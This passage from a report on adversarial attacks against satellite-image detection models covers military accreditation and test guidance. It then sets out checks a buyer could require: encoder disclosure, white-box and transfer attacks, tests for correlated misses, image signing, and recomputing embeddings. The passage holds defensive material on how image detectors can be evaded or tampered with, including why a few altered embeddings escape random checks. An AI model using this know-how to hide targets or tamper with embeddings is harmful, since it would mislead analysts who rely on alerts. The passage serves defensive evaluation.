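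The risk from a shared encoder probably differs between users. For a heavily retrained model on a classified network, it is much smaller than other risks, such as insiders and decoys. A company that sells automated alerts from a frozen public encoder on an ordinary cloud service is more exposed, especially if nobody looks at the images behind the alerts. Relief agencies and crop insurers may use this kind of setup more often than armed forces do.

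### Checks a buyer could require

NGA vets image-reading models through a programme called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models. According to NGA's official notice, the programme evaluates "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". This wording describes how a developer builds and tests a model, and those procedures could be sound even if the developer never ran a strong attack. In 2026, the agency invited companies to a 90-day accreditation campaign, which was due to end on 21 July according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026). Neither SpaceNews nor DefenseScoop gives any model's accuracy under attack in its account of the programme.

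Other official documents set broad aims. The Pentagon's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) advises testers to examine how people and machines work together and whether users trust a system too much or too little. The Pentagon memo that made the Maven Smart System a permanent programme promises "rigorous testing and evaluation standards". DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, still treats adversarial robustness as a research problem, so a buyer cannot simply demand a model that resists every attack.

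A buyer can demand that the seller name the encoder and version used for each sensor, say which layers it retrained, and disclose any public model the weights are derived from. This would take almost no effort and would reveal when two supposedly independent products share an encoder.

The seller should then attack the complete system, including resampling and any filters, with full knowledge of the weights. In a second test, the seller should use only the public model from which the encoder was derived, because that is what an outsider would have. For both tests, the seller should report the perturbation budget in reflectance and also try random noise of the same strength. The results should cover false detections as well as missed targets, at the confidence threshold the buyer will use.

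For products that combine sensors, the buyer should ask what share of the same test targets both detectors miss. If that share is well above the product of their separate miss rates, the detectors do not fail independently. The test has to include attacks on each image alone and on both together.

Digital signatures can protect the files. The satellite operator signs each image when it finishes processing, and the detector's software rejects any image that has changed since. A signature does not help if the attacker altered the scene or got into the operator's systems before the signing. Legitimate changes, such as cutting an image into tiles, also invalidate the signature, so each later step must sign its own output.

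Embeddings need the same treatment, along with spot checks in which the supplier recomputes some of them from the original images. If someone has altered 1% of a collection, checking 300 embeddings at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one altered embedding. Random checks are much less likely to catch an attack that alters only a few. If someone has altered 10 of the 12.1 million embeddings in Rahman and colleagues' collection, 100,000 checks have only an 8% chance of finding one. A buyer should therefore have every embedding recomputed for the few sites that matter most.

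Finally, someone should check images in which the model found nothing. In the example with 100,000 tiles, an attack that cuts detection to 30% leaves 70 targets hidden among nearly 99,000 unflagged tiles. An analyst would have to inspect roughly 4,000 of those at random for a 95% chance of seeing at least one target. Regularly running the detector on new images of places where the buyer already knows what is present, such as its own airfields, takes less work. A sudden drop in detections there would reveal a general failure or a tampered model, but not an attack confined to the enemy's bases.
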